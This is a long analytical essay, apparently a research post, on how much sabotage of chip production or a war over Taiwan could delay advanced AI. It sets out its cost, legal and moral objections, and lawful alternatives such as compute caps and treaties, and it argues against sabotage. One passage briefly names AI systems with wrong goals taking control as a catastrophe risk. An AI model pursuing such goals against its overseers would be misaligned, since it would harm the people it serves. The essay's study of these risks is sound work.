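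*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a developer that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Moving the customers' share to research would gain it just under three months. A developer that used half of its compute for customers and a fifth for research would gain more than a year. So the companies with the most customers would have the most room to protect their research, but they would also give up the most income by doing so. That lost income may be growing, because Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, as summarised in its *Our latest work*, found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

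Chips can move quickly within a company, at least between research projects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI found that work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed, although some of the chips were presumably doing less valuable work.

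A developer could also move compute from experiments to the final training run. If the final run normally gets 10% of research compute, doubling its share to 20% reduces the compute for experiments by only a ninth. With an ε of 0.45, the next model's time horizon would be 37% longer, equivalent to about three months of progress when time horizons double every seven months. In the compute model, this gain outweighs the lost experiments, yet developers haven't made the change. Either experiments are more valuable than the model assumes, or much of the work counted as experiments is preparation for the final run.

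Larsen and Dean want to do the opposite and move compute away from capabilities research, to slow AI down. They estimate that limiting this research to 15% of a developer's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. If developers now use 64%, as in their example, that is a cut of more than three-quarters. Their estimate is rough, but it suggests that even a cut this deep might delay AI by only about a year once AI does much of the research.

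## Was a delay of several years ever realistic?

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, the 2026 study of attacks on computing power, estimates how much later the United States or China would build superintelligence after losing AI compute, chip production, or both. The estimated delay is roughly one to five years, and at most three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

The post summarises a longer paper, whose appendix explains the method, and the author has published the code. Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the critique of MAIM discussed earlier, mentored the author. The author says the post doesn't represent the views of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

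### What goes into the model

The author first chooses a target, such as the effective compute a developer would need to train a superintelligence, and then forecasts how much compute each country will have. The growth in world compute comes from Romeo Dean's forecast, and Epoch AI's data help divide the total between countries and companies. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author expects China to lose some of its legal imports, smuggled chips and access to chips abroad.

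The author also had to model how compute leads to better algorithms, and used the method of the AI Futures Model, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) built to forecast when AI will surpass people. In that model, developers use chips both for experiments and for AI systems that help design and run the experiments, so AI speeds up AI research. The author then removed compute from the forecast and calculated how much later the country would reach the target.

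Losing existing compute causes surprisingly little delay while supply is growing fast. Take the earlier example of a stock that triples every year, and suppose 90% of it disappears once while production carries on. The lag is about two years at first, but new chips soon make up for the old ones:

after one year: 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 units instead of 3, a lag of about four months

after two years: 2.1 + 6 = 8.1 units instead of 9, a lag of about five weeks

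Losing production matters more, because most of the chips a developer will use to reach a distant milestone haven't been made yet. But this effect is large mainly in the early years.

### Why the delay shrinks near the end

The AI Futures Model's developers have also calculated what happens when a company permanently loses 90% of its research compute. In their median case, progress takes about six times as long as it would if compute had stopped growing, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

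Progress doesn't slow tenfold, because the company keeps looking for better algorithms while its training runs crawl along. When it finally reaches a given level of capability, it has better algorithms than it would have had at that level with all its chips. In the notation of the last section, the slowdown is

N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

where r is how many times slower research goes at first, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β = 1 and research starts out 3.6 times slower, N is the square root of 36, or 6.

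If the company was T years from its target, the delay is

delay = (N − 1) × T

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses 18 months as the time it would take, at full speed, to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top human scientists in every field. A permanent tenfold cut at the start of that period would cause a delay of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 years, while the same cut with five weeks left would cause one of about six months.

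The study's author reported almost the same pattern in a comment. If the leading developer lost 90% of its present and future compute, the delay was about seven and a half years for an early attack and six months for one just before superintelligence. The close match is partly luck, and both calculations use the same model of software progress, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both figures assume that the chips stay lost. The study's main estimate of one to five years is lower because a real developer would replace them.

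A simpler rule of thumb gives a similar answer for a one-off loss. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, having ten times as much compute as a rival is worth a lead of about one to two years. That rule describes two countries whose advances spread quickly between them, so the delay might be longer for a leader with nobody to copy.

### Pooling the chips that survive

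The country can make up for a very large loss of compute by giving most of what survives to its leading developer, as the study allows, because most of its chips normally don't contribute to that developer's research.

Suppose the leading developer has a fifth of the country's AI compute and uses 37% of that to serve customers, the study's starting figure. Its research gets

0.2 × 0.63 = 12.6%

of the country's compute. After pooling, it gets 90% of whatever is left. The country could therefore lose 86% of its compute before the leader's research had fewer chips than before. If nothing had been lost, pooling would give that research seven times as much compute, which is worth about 1.8 years of growth when compute triples every year.

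The benefit of pooling chips shrinks as AI companies take over more of the world's supply. The study assumes that serving customers falls to about 9% of the leader's compute. If the leader also had half of the country's chips, its research would already be using 45.5% of the country's compute. Pooling would only double that, which is worth about seven months.

Both calculations treat chips as interchangeable, which makes pooling look easier than it would be. The government would be pooling chips of different designs, in data centres owned by different companies. Chips that are far apart can still run separate experiments, but they are much less useful for one huge training run. Many chips would also be busy with work that people care about, such as running hospitals' software or choosing what appears on social media, and their owners would object to losing them. A government could probably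 override those objections during a war, but it might find this harder after a single unexplained explosion.

### Who would pay for the rebuilding?

The study assumes that building would continue on schedule after an attack, but that would require someone to replace the private investors whom the attack scared off. The author thinks the government might step in, because it would see anything worth attacking as worth funding.

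That would be very expensive. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion in 2026, in one of the largest peacetime industrial build-ups in history. They are spending this much because they expect customers to pay for AI. Under the pooling plan, the leading developer would drop its customers and most of its competitors would lose their chips. The plan would therefore cut off much of the income that pays for new data centres, just when the government needed someone to keep building them.

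So a government would struggle to get the full benefit of pooling compute and keep the building schedule unchanged unless taxpayers paid for nearly everything. Over several years, a government that pooled half of the compute and left the rest earning money might do better than one that took 90%.

If the attack hits production, money also can't buy the chips that factories can no longer make. Recovery then depends on how fast the toolmakers can deliver, and they are already behind on their orders. The post describes production as staying down "for years", but the number of years matters a lot. A three-year repair might leave AI compute one year behind if the industry kept expanding elsewhere, but would leave it three years behind if the industry stopped growing.

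These problems would make the delay longer than the study suggests, but a frightened government could shorten it by spending more than private companies had planned to.

### What if AI doesn't speed up its own research?

The author concludes that a determined country can't be stopped for good, and says this conclusion depends on an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve so fast that lost hardware no longer matters much. As the last section explained, nobody knows whether the research feedback loop is strong enough to cause one.

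A small extension of the last section's model shows how much depends on it. Suppose compute stops growing and algorithms improve at a rate of

growth of A = 1.25 × A^(s − 1)

where A starts at 1 and s is the strength of the loop. With s = 0, AI gives no help and this is the model we had before. The table gives the time it takes to make algorithms 100 times better, first with the existing chips and then with research running at a quarter of the speed because most of those chips are gone.

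| Strength of the loop | Years with compute frozen | Years at a quarter of the research speed | Extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 317 | 238 |
| 0.6 | 10.6 | 42 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 15 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

A delay of 238 years is unrealistic. Without a strong loop, developers can make little progress with the chips they have, so the delay depends on how long production takes to recover. With a strong loop, they reach advanced AI in under six years even if production never recovers. This puts an upper limit on the delay in the study, unlike in models without a loop, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues.

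The models also differ because they measure different things. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the length of task AI can do when spending slows gradually and never speeds up again. The study's author estimates when one country reaches superintelligence after a sudden loss, with the government pooling chips and paying for new ones. Whitfill and colleagues' model would also give a fairly short delay if it were applied to a two-year interruption followed by a full recovery.

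The average loop strengths in the last section were about 0.2 to 0.6, and possibly higher for the latest systems. If those figures are right, superintelligence is further away than the study assumes, and losing chip production would matter more than it finds. The three-year upper limit for a late attack would then have little support.

### How long would a war over Taiwan set AI back?

People have thought much more about losing TSMC in a war than about losing it to sabotage. War estimates are a useful comparison because a war would probably do more damage and make repairs harder. They also include harms that sabotage might not cause, such as the loss of researchers, trade and investment.

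Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that war, among other disasters, would delay AI that could cheaply do the work of people. They gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would push this kind of AI past that year:

0.40 × 0.75 = 30%

The 75% figure doesn't directly measure the length of the delay. If AI was going to arrive in 2041, a two-year delay would be enough to miss the deadline. When a reader asked about TSMC, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that losing it would probably delay AI by a handful of years if this happened before developers had enough hardware.

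They reached this figure by adding up the work involved. Nvidia would have to bid for capacity at Samsung, which would have to see which existing contracts it could get out of. Engineers would have to adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process, start production and fix the early faults. Apple and TSMC's other customers would be looking for capacity too, so the industry would have to build new fabs. TSMC's fabs abroad would take some of the work.

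The times given earlier for moving a design between foundries and for building TSMC's first Arizona fab support most of this. A partial recovery after one or two years and a fuller one after about five seems plausible, if experienced engineers are available.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought in 2023 that Nvidia couldn't outbid Apple, which made about $10 billion in profit a month and would lose it without chips. But how much a company can bid for a wafer depends on how much that wafer earns. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI processors. If half of them work and end up in accelerators that sell for $30,000 each, the wafer supports $900,000 of sales. The same wafer could hold about 600 phone processors. If 90% of those work and end up in $800 phones, it supports about $430,000 of sales. Nvidia could probably have paid more than Apple for at least some wafers, and AI companies did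 outbid phone makers in the following years.

Their other scenario has held up better. They suggested that by 2035 Nvidia might already be using most of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's, so it would have nowhere to move its production. As the AI industry grows larger and richer, it leaves less spare manufacturing capacity for an emergency.

A 2022 forum post gave a much longer estimate, claiming that the loss of Taiwan's chip industry would push world production down to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Its author argued that replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, that fabs in other countries also needed Taiwanese materials, and that engineers elsewhere would take decades to learn what Taiwan's engineers know.

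World output could fall to early-2000s levels only if the big chip factories in South Korea and the United States also stopped for years because they couldn't replace the materials they buy from Taiwan. Businesses would have an enormous incentive to make those materials elsewhere, and chipmakers found substitutes quickly after the 1993 resin explosion. The post was also published before TSMC's Arizona fab started production.

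The argument about engineers is harder to dismiss. In the discussion accompanying the post, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that new fabs would take at least a few years, with no guarantee of good yields when they opened. He thought the industry would be at least a decade behind if Taiwan's engineers were also unavailable. Hassan Khan, a policy researcher in the same discussion, expected some engineers and foreign suppliers to leave Taiwan and bring their knowledge with them, though putting it to use would take time.

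The gap between the estimates of a few years and 15 years comes mostly from different assumptions about people and suppliers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that companies outside Taiwan can take over the work and improve with practice. The longer estimate assumes that these companies must relearn much of it from the beginning. After sabotage short of war, most of Taiwan's engineers would still be there and would want to help, so the shorter estimate is the better guide.

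Even 15 years of low chip production wouldn't necessarily delay AI by 15 years. AI developers would keep their existing chips and algorithms, and could outbid other customers for new chips. They would be set back much more if the world also lost the ability to make advanced chips, but the post doesn't distinguish this from low production.

Forecasts of war are less certain than they look. In July 2021 six superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 36% over 15 years by assuming a constant risk. The five years have now passed without such a conflict, which is consistent with the 14% forecast but gives no support to the higher estimates.

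### Three dates at which someone might have acted

Different dates can be compared fairly by assuming that in each case the world loses most of its advanced chip production for two years, then estimating how much later AI would reach the level it had, or was about to reach, in 2026.

In 2012 it wasn't clear which chips would matter most for AI. That summer, researchers at Google announced that they had used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a neural network that learned to recognise cats in videos. A few months later, three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, which they had trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for gaming. Later AI systems were mostly trained on graphics chips too. But in early 2012, someone planning to slow AI would probably have looked first at Intel, which then led in advanced chips but went on to play a much smaller part in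 AI than Nvidia and TSMC.

A very large disruption might still not have delayed AI by much. The cards that AI researchers needed were a tiny part of world production. Even if a disruption had set all chip technology back by two years and the industry had never caught up, AI would have lost less than two years. At the same level of spending, the setback would have roughly halved the compute used for each leading system, but developers were normally raising their spending fast enough to make up for that in six months.

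That calculation assumes the shortage didn't put people off deep learning, the method behind AlexNet. If it had, the delay could have been longer, because AI research depended on a few groups with little money. But the industry would have had more than a decade to catch up before 2026. A delay of a few months at most seems more likely than one of several years.

AI's dependence on the semiconductor supply chain was much clearer by 2020 to 2022. Nvidia and Google both relied on TSMC for their main AI accelerators, and GPT-3 had shown how much a language model could gain from more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock had tripled every year, it would have been about 740,000 at the end of 2022. The true figure was probably lower, because the stock grew faster than that in 2023.

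A smaller stock of chips doesn't necessarily mean a longer delay. If compute triples every year, losing two years of growth sets the industry back two years whether it starts with one chip or a million. The stock matters because it determines what developers can still do while they wait. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so losing production that spring would barely have delayed it. But developers would have had to wait for new chips to train the leading systems of 2025, because the chips of 2022 couldn't have done it in any reasonable time, even with much better algorithms.

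AI companies could have outbid other buyers in a moderate shortage, so losing a third of output might have delayed AI by a few months or not at all. Losing most of the output could have delayed it by one to three years, depending on how much the industry expanded elsewhere. Car, phone and computer makers were already desperate for chips, so the industry wouldn't have needed rich AI companies to pay for the rebuilding.

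In 2026 the same loss would hit a richer and better prepared AI industry. Developers have far more chips to keep working with, governments would be more willing to pool them, and companies and governments have stronger reasons to rebuild. But AI now uses so much of the advanced output that it could take fewer chips from other buyers, and replacing TSMC's share would require more equipment than ever. A delay of around one to two years seems reasonable if AI still needs many more chips to reach the next milestone. If AI is already close to speeding up its own research, the delay might be only a few months.

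| Start date | What people could know | Chips AI could fall back on | Likely delay after losing most advanced production for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Very little about which chips would matter | Gaming cards and ordinary processors, in small numbers but easy to find | A few months at most |
| 2020 to 2022 | Compute was clearly useful, its limits were unknown | Fewer than a million H100 equivalents | One to three years |
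| 2026 | AI already does part of AI research | More than 20 million H100 equivalents | A few months to two years |

These ranges are rough judgements, not direct outputs of a model. The delay could be longer at the two later dates if production stayed down for much more than two years, as it might in a war that cut Taiwan's engineers off from the rest of the world. That is the main way a delay of several years could happen, and it goes well beyond what people usually mean by sabotage.

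### Why the evidence arrives late

According to the study, attacks on computing power would delay AI most when there is least evidence to justify them. The study argues that before launching such an attack, a Chinese government would have to believe that the United States was about to build superintelligence, that America would use it to overpower China, and that China could tolerate the American response. The first belief is the hardest to hold early, and by the time convincing evidence of powerful AI appears, most of the chips that matter are already running.

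An attack can come too early, though, as the 2012 case shows. If chip production catches up with its baseline, an attack ten years before the milestone may have no effect by then. The study's case for early attacks depends on the assumption that production stays low until the milestone. With a normal recovery, the longest delay would come from a disruption a few years before the milestone. That date is hard to choose when forecasters disagree by decades about when the milestone will arrive.

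Some officials saw the importance of compute fairly early. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that he and his colleagues expected in 2021 and 2022 that more compute would keep making AI much more powerful. That expectation was enough for them to respond with export controls, but a government would want to be much more certain before attacking another country's factories.

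Governments can also look at the same evidence and disagree. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret. But it notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If that doubt persists, Chinese leaders could have good intelligence about American projects and still see no reason to act until it is too late.

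Threats of sabotage have the same timing problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* explains that a deterrent needs a clear red line that triggers the response. In 2021 nobody could have named a specific AI achievement that would justify disabling a country's chip supply. Such a line is easier to define now that AI systems do some of the research at AI companies, but stopping chip production after a rival had crossed it would come too late to do much.

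A war over Taiwan might come late for the same reason. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that progress towards powerful AI would itself make war more likely, because other countries would see that they had little time left to react. Wars provoked in this way would tend to start after developers had already installed much of the hardware they need. A war that started early for unrelated reasons could delay AI for longer.

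## What would a delay have cost, and would it have made AI safer?

### The case for more time

People who want to delay AI mostly want time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. If developers build very capable systems before anyone knows how to align them, the result might be an irreversible disaster. A delay would also give governments time to pass laws and appoint inspectors, and the public time to understand what is coming and have a say in it.

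*Against racing to AGI* lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI systems with the wrong goals might take control, or a small group might use obedient systems to seize power. Fear of a rival's AI might lead a country to start a preventive war. Rapid change might break down one part of society after another, or people might gradually hand over decisions until they had no control left. These risks depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others.

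Waiting has a price too, because AI might save lives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost 6 million lives. To save more lives than it cost, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by

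6 million ÷ 100 million = 6 percentage points

if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, but only by

6 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.08 percentage points

if it would kill everyone. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept an even smaller reduction. So anyone who takes human extinction seriously has a strong reason to want a delay, provided the extra time really makes AI safer.

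Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a good way to measure how much safety an extra year would add.

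### Would sabotage have supplied useful time?

Amodei thinks the calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He thinks studying them to prevent those problems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. *Against racing to AGI* describes a similar argument by supporters of racing, which is that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems may be able to do some of the alignment research themselves.

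If this is right, a delay is most useful after AI has become worth studying and before it becomes too dangerous. Suppose AI becomes worth studying in 2024 and too dangerous in 2028, which gives researchers four years. Sabotage in 2020 might delay both dates by a year, to 2025 and 2029, and researchers would still have four years. A slowdown that began in 2025 could delay only the second date, to 2029, and give them five years.

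This is a serious problem for sabotage as a safety measure, because an attack on chip production would delay advanced AI the most if it came years beforehand, when alignment researchers could make the least use of the extra time.

An early delay would have had some value, because researchers could have used the time to work on theory, train students and develop ways to check what chips are doing. Governments could have prepared too, but most gave AI little attention until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If sabotage had delayed ChatGPT, it would probably have delayed much of that attention as well.

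A chip shortage would also leave safety researchers with less compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer uses 4% of its compute for research that isn't meant to make AI more capable. If the developer lost half its compute and divided the rest in the same proportions, these researchers would lose half of theirs. The reallocation that Larsen and Dean propose would also slow AI down, but it would raise these researchers' share to 11%, nearly tripling their compute.

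### What would an interruption cost?

The closest published estimates are of the cost of a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its economic output. A year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of output, or about $5.9 trillion on the same basis. The blockade is the better comparison with sabotage because most of its cost comes from a shortage of chips.

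The blockade estimate starts with Taiwan's share of chipmaking capacity in 2024, which was 62% for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. It then assumes that factories' output falls as much as their chip supply. Output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output (by coincidence, the same figure as the total loss), so their own losses would come to between

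0.3 × 5.3% ≈ 1.6% and 0.6 × 5.3% ≈ 3.2%

of world output. The rest comes from their suppliers, such as steelmakers that sell to car factories, and from new tariffs and falling financial markets.

The method probably overstates some of the damage because it assumes, as did the planners who bombed Germany's ball-bearing plants, that manufacturers can't save scarce parts for their most valuable products. Bloomberg Economics accepts that stockpiles could reduce the damage, but it also warns that a crash in AI investment could make the damage worse than its model estimates.

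Older estimates are lower. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a conservative estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that chip-using industries would lose about $1.6 trillion in a year-long blockade. *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions may trigger…* (Hunter, 2023) gives a Rhodium estimate of $2 trillion in losses for the whole world economy.

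If sabotage stopped the same chips as a blockade for two years, it would cost roughly $4 trillion to $12 trillion, at $2 trillion to $5.9 trillion a year. The total would be the same whether this delayed AI by a year or three months, but the cost per year of delay would be four times as high for the three-month delay. Sabotage that spared older chips would cost less, since cars and household goods mostly use those.

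Much of the harm would fall on people with no connection to AI. When Philips recalled millions of breathing machines during the 2021 chip shortage, its rival ResMed couldn't get enough chips to meet patients' demand for replacements. ResMed eventually redesigned one machine to work without a wireless communications chip. A larger shortage would affect scanners, patient monitors and insulin pumps too, and hospitals can't easily switch to equipment that regulators haven't approved.

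Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that carmakers need. Bloomberg Economics estimates that up to 1.9 million vehicles from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen alone are at risk in 2026. Ambulances, buses and delivery vans need chips too. With fewer new vehicles, people would keep driving older, less safe ones.

Poor countries would have the most trouble paying the higher prices that *Slowing Moore's Law* warns about. Many poor families use a cheap phone as their bank. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that mobile money had lifted about 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty. Those households would be competing for chips with some of the richest companies in the world. In a moderate shortage, sabotage meant to slow AI might therefore leave poor people without phones before it deprived AI developers of any accelerators.

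### Crime, war and consent

Anyone who sabotaged a chip factory could go to prison for many years, and longer if someone died. In many countries it would also count as terrorism if the saboteur aimed to intimidate the public or force a government to change its policy.

An attack by a state could be an act of war. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other but allows self-defense against an armed attack. Neither secrecy nor the claim that a target might become dangerous makes an attack legal. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, even though Israel said it was preventing an Iraqi atomic bomb. Attacking factories that mostly make chips for civilians would be even harder to justify.

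Even a friendly government would gravely wrong its partner by sabotaging the partner's chip industry. Hunter describes a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal which suggested that the United States could deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip industry. A reply in the next issue objected that this meant telling partners that America would help blow up the one industry that makes them economically important.

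Sabotage also faces a moral objection that doesn't depend on the law. The patients, drivers and factory workers who would suffer haven't threatened anyone or agreed to be harmed. Most people think it is wrong to injure innocent people to bring a larger benefit to others, and that injuring them needs far more justification than failing to help them.

AI developers also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. This is a good reason for governments to restrain the developers, but it doesn't make it fair to harm a patient waiting for a ventilator. Some philosophers would allow harming innocent people when the only alternative is a catastrophe, but they would normally require good evidence of the threat, a reasonable chance of success and no less harmful way to prevent it. Sabotaging chip production does badly on all three, because it works best before there is good evidence, the delay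 may be short, and governments have barely tried the lawful ways to slow AI.

### How a delay could make things worse

A temporary restraint can create a hardware overhang, in which developers have enough compute for much stronger AI than exists. Progress can then jump once the restraint ends. If developers stopped training new models for two years while the stock of chips kept tripling each year, they would have nine times as many chips when they started again. Sabotage creates less of an overhang because it stops chips from piling up.

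But compute could jump during the recovery. In the earlier example, where output fell by 90% for two years and then returned to its baseline, the stock rose from 1.8 units to 19.8 in the following year, an elevenfold increase instead of the usual threefold one. Developers would also have spent two years looking for algorithms that get more out of few chips. AI would probably still be slightly behind where it would have been without the sabotage, and real factories would probably recover more gradually than in this example. Even so, safety researchers and governments would have less time to react to each new system during the catch-up.

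Sabotage could also make AI less safe by making its development more secretive. A government that thought someone had attacked its chip supply would probably treat AI as a military matter and might pool the surviving compute in a national project. Outside researchers would then find it harder to examine the systems, and officials might overlook warning signs for fear of falling behind. Secrecy would have some benefits, since the models would be harder for rivals to steal and companies in the same country would stop racing each other. But governments would race each other instead, and the suspected attack would have made them more afraid of each other.

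A slowdown could also give the lead to developers who care less about safety. If American companies slowed down, however, Chinese developers would have less to copy, which would make it harder for them to take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research.

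This reply is weaker for sabotage. American developers use most of TSMC's AI chips, while China is building its own supply. If America's stock of compute stood still at nine units and China's doubled every year from one, China would catch up in

log 9 ÷ log 2 ≈ 3.2 years

China probably couldn't double its compute that fast with its own factories, so this is closer to a worst case. Still, a deliberate slowdown would preserve America's compute advantage, while losing TSMC would gradually shrink it.

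Finally, an attack in the name of AI safety could discredit everyone who warns about AI. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American protests in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones won support for civil rights, while violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans. But in online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson and his colleagues found that people identified more with a moderate group when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Those participants only read about radical protesters, though, which is very different from losing a job or a medical device because of them. An attack would also give politicians who oppose AI regulation an easy way to dismiss its supporters.

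### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several groups could each sabotage chip production, and all of them want only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is dangerous despite their good motives, since the sabotage will happen if even one group is overconfident enough to act.

If an action is harmful and each group has a chance p of wrongly thinking it is good, the chance that at least one of N groups goes ahead is

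1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues consider an action whose true value is negative, by as much as the typical error in each group's judgement. One group alone would get it wrong about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. With ten, it is

1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 82%

although each group is right five times out of six.

The formula assumes that the groups make independent mistakes, but people who worry about AI often read the same essays, so their mistakes are probably related. That makes it less likely that just one group goes wrong and more likely that many do together, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right.

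Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should pool what they know, demand a much larger expected benefit before acting alone, or leave the decision to the group. Where existing laws settle who may decide, following them usually solves the problem. The law clearly forbids sabotage by a private group. It helps less with states, because they have no world government to defer to, and the country with the most alarming estimate is the most likely to attack.

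The physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how this can happen. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce a huge explosion, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much deference, as Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit. Much of what we now call progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, when most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. Unlike a saboteur,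 who would decide for the public, Ellsberg gave people information and let them decide what to do with it.

The unilateralist's curse is also a reason to restrain AI developers, because if several companies can build a dangerous system, the most optimistic one will build it first. The curse applies in reverse when any one party can spoil something good. For example, a single country with enough chips could wreck a treaty by refusing to join.

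### How much time could lawful measures gain?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a slowdown in three steps. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

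The heads of several rival companies supported the proposed slowdown, but governments were less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

The "extra year or two" is Amodei's aim, and his specific measures might gain much less time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes speed limits, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's trial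 of a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain two or three days.

Stronger measures could gain more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap on compute for capabilities research would gain about a year. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving the best models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Customers would get more AI during the pause, but the chips would still be there when it ended, so this plan could create a larger overhang than sabotage.

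A treaty could last longer. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would pause frontier AI development for a couple of years, then let it continue under a gradually rising limit. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. That seems a fair description of the politics in 2026, though a frightening accident could change them.

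To enforce the treaty, both countries would have to know where the AI chips were. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and that buyers would need permission to resell chips. Registration alone doesn't delay anything, but without it neither country could check that the other was keeping to a limit. Astral Codex Ten guesses that these rules would raise AI chip prices by a few percent. Even 3% of the $670 billion that America's largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026 would be about $20 billion, a tiny fraction of the cost of losing Taiwan's chips.

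| Measure | Time gained | Main costs and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that stops most advanced production for two years, in 2026 | A few months to two years | Roughly $4 trillion to $12 trillion, harm to bystanders, possible war |
| Chip registration and inspection | None alone | Slightly dearer AI chips, more power for regulators |
| Treaty between the United States and China (Plan A) | A pause of a couple of years, then slower progress | Later benefits from AI, little political support so far |
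| Amodei's coordinated slowdown | Aims for one to two years | Needs rivals and governments to cooperate |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Two to five months | Slower AI research at the companies that comply |
| Cap of 15% on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Needs auditors, companies could switch chips back |

Any of these measures might fail, but a failed attack could do more harm than a failed negotiation. Negotiators who don't get a treaty have lost some time and can try again. A failed attack could still injure people and start a war. It would also make a treaty harder to reach, because a government that had just been attacked would be reluctant to tell its rivals where its remaining chips were.

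### Who would control the controllers?

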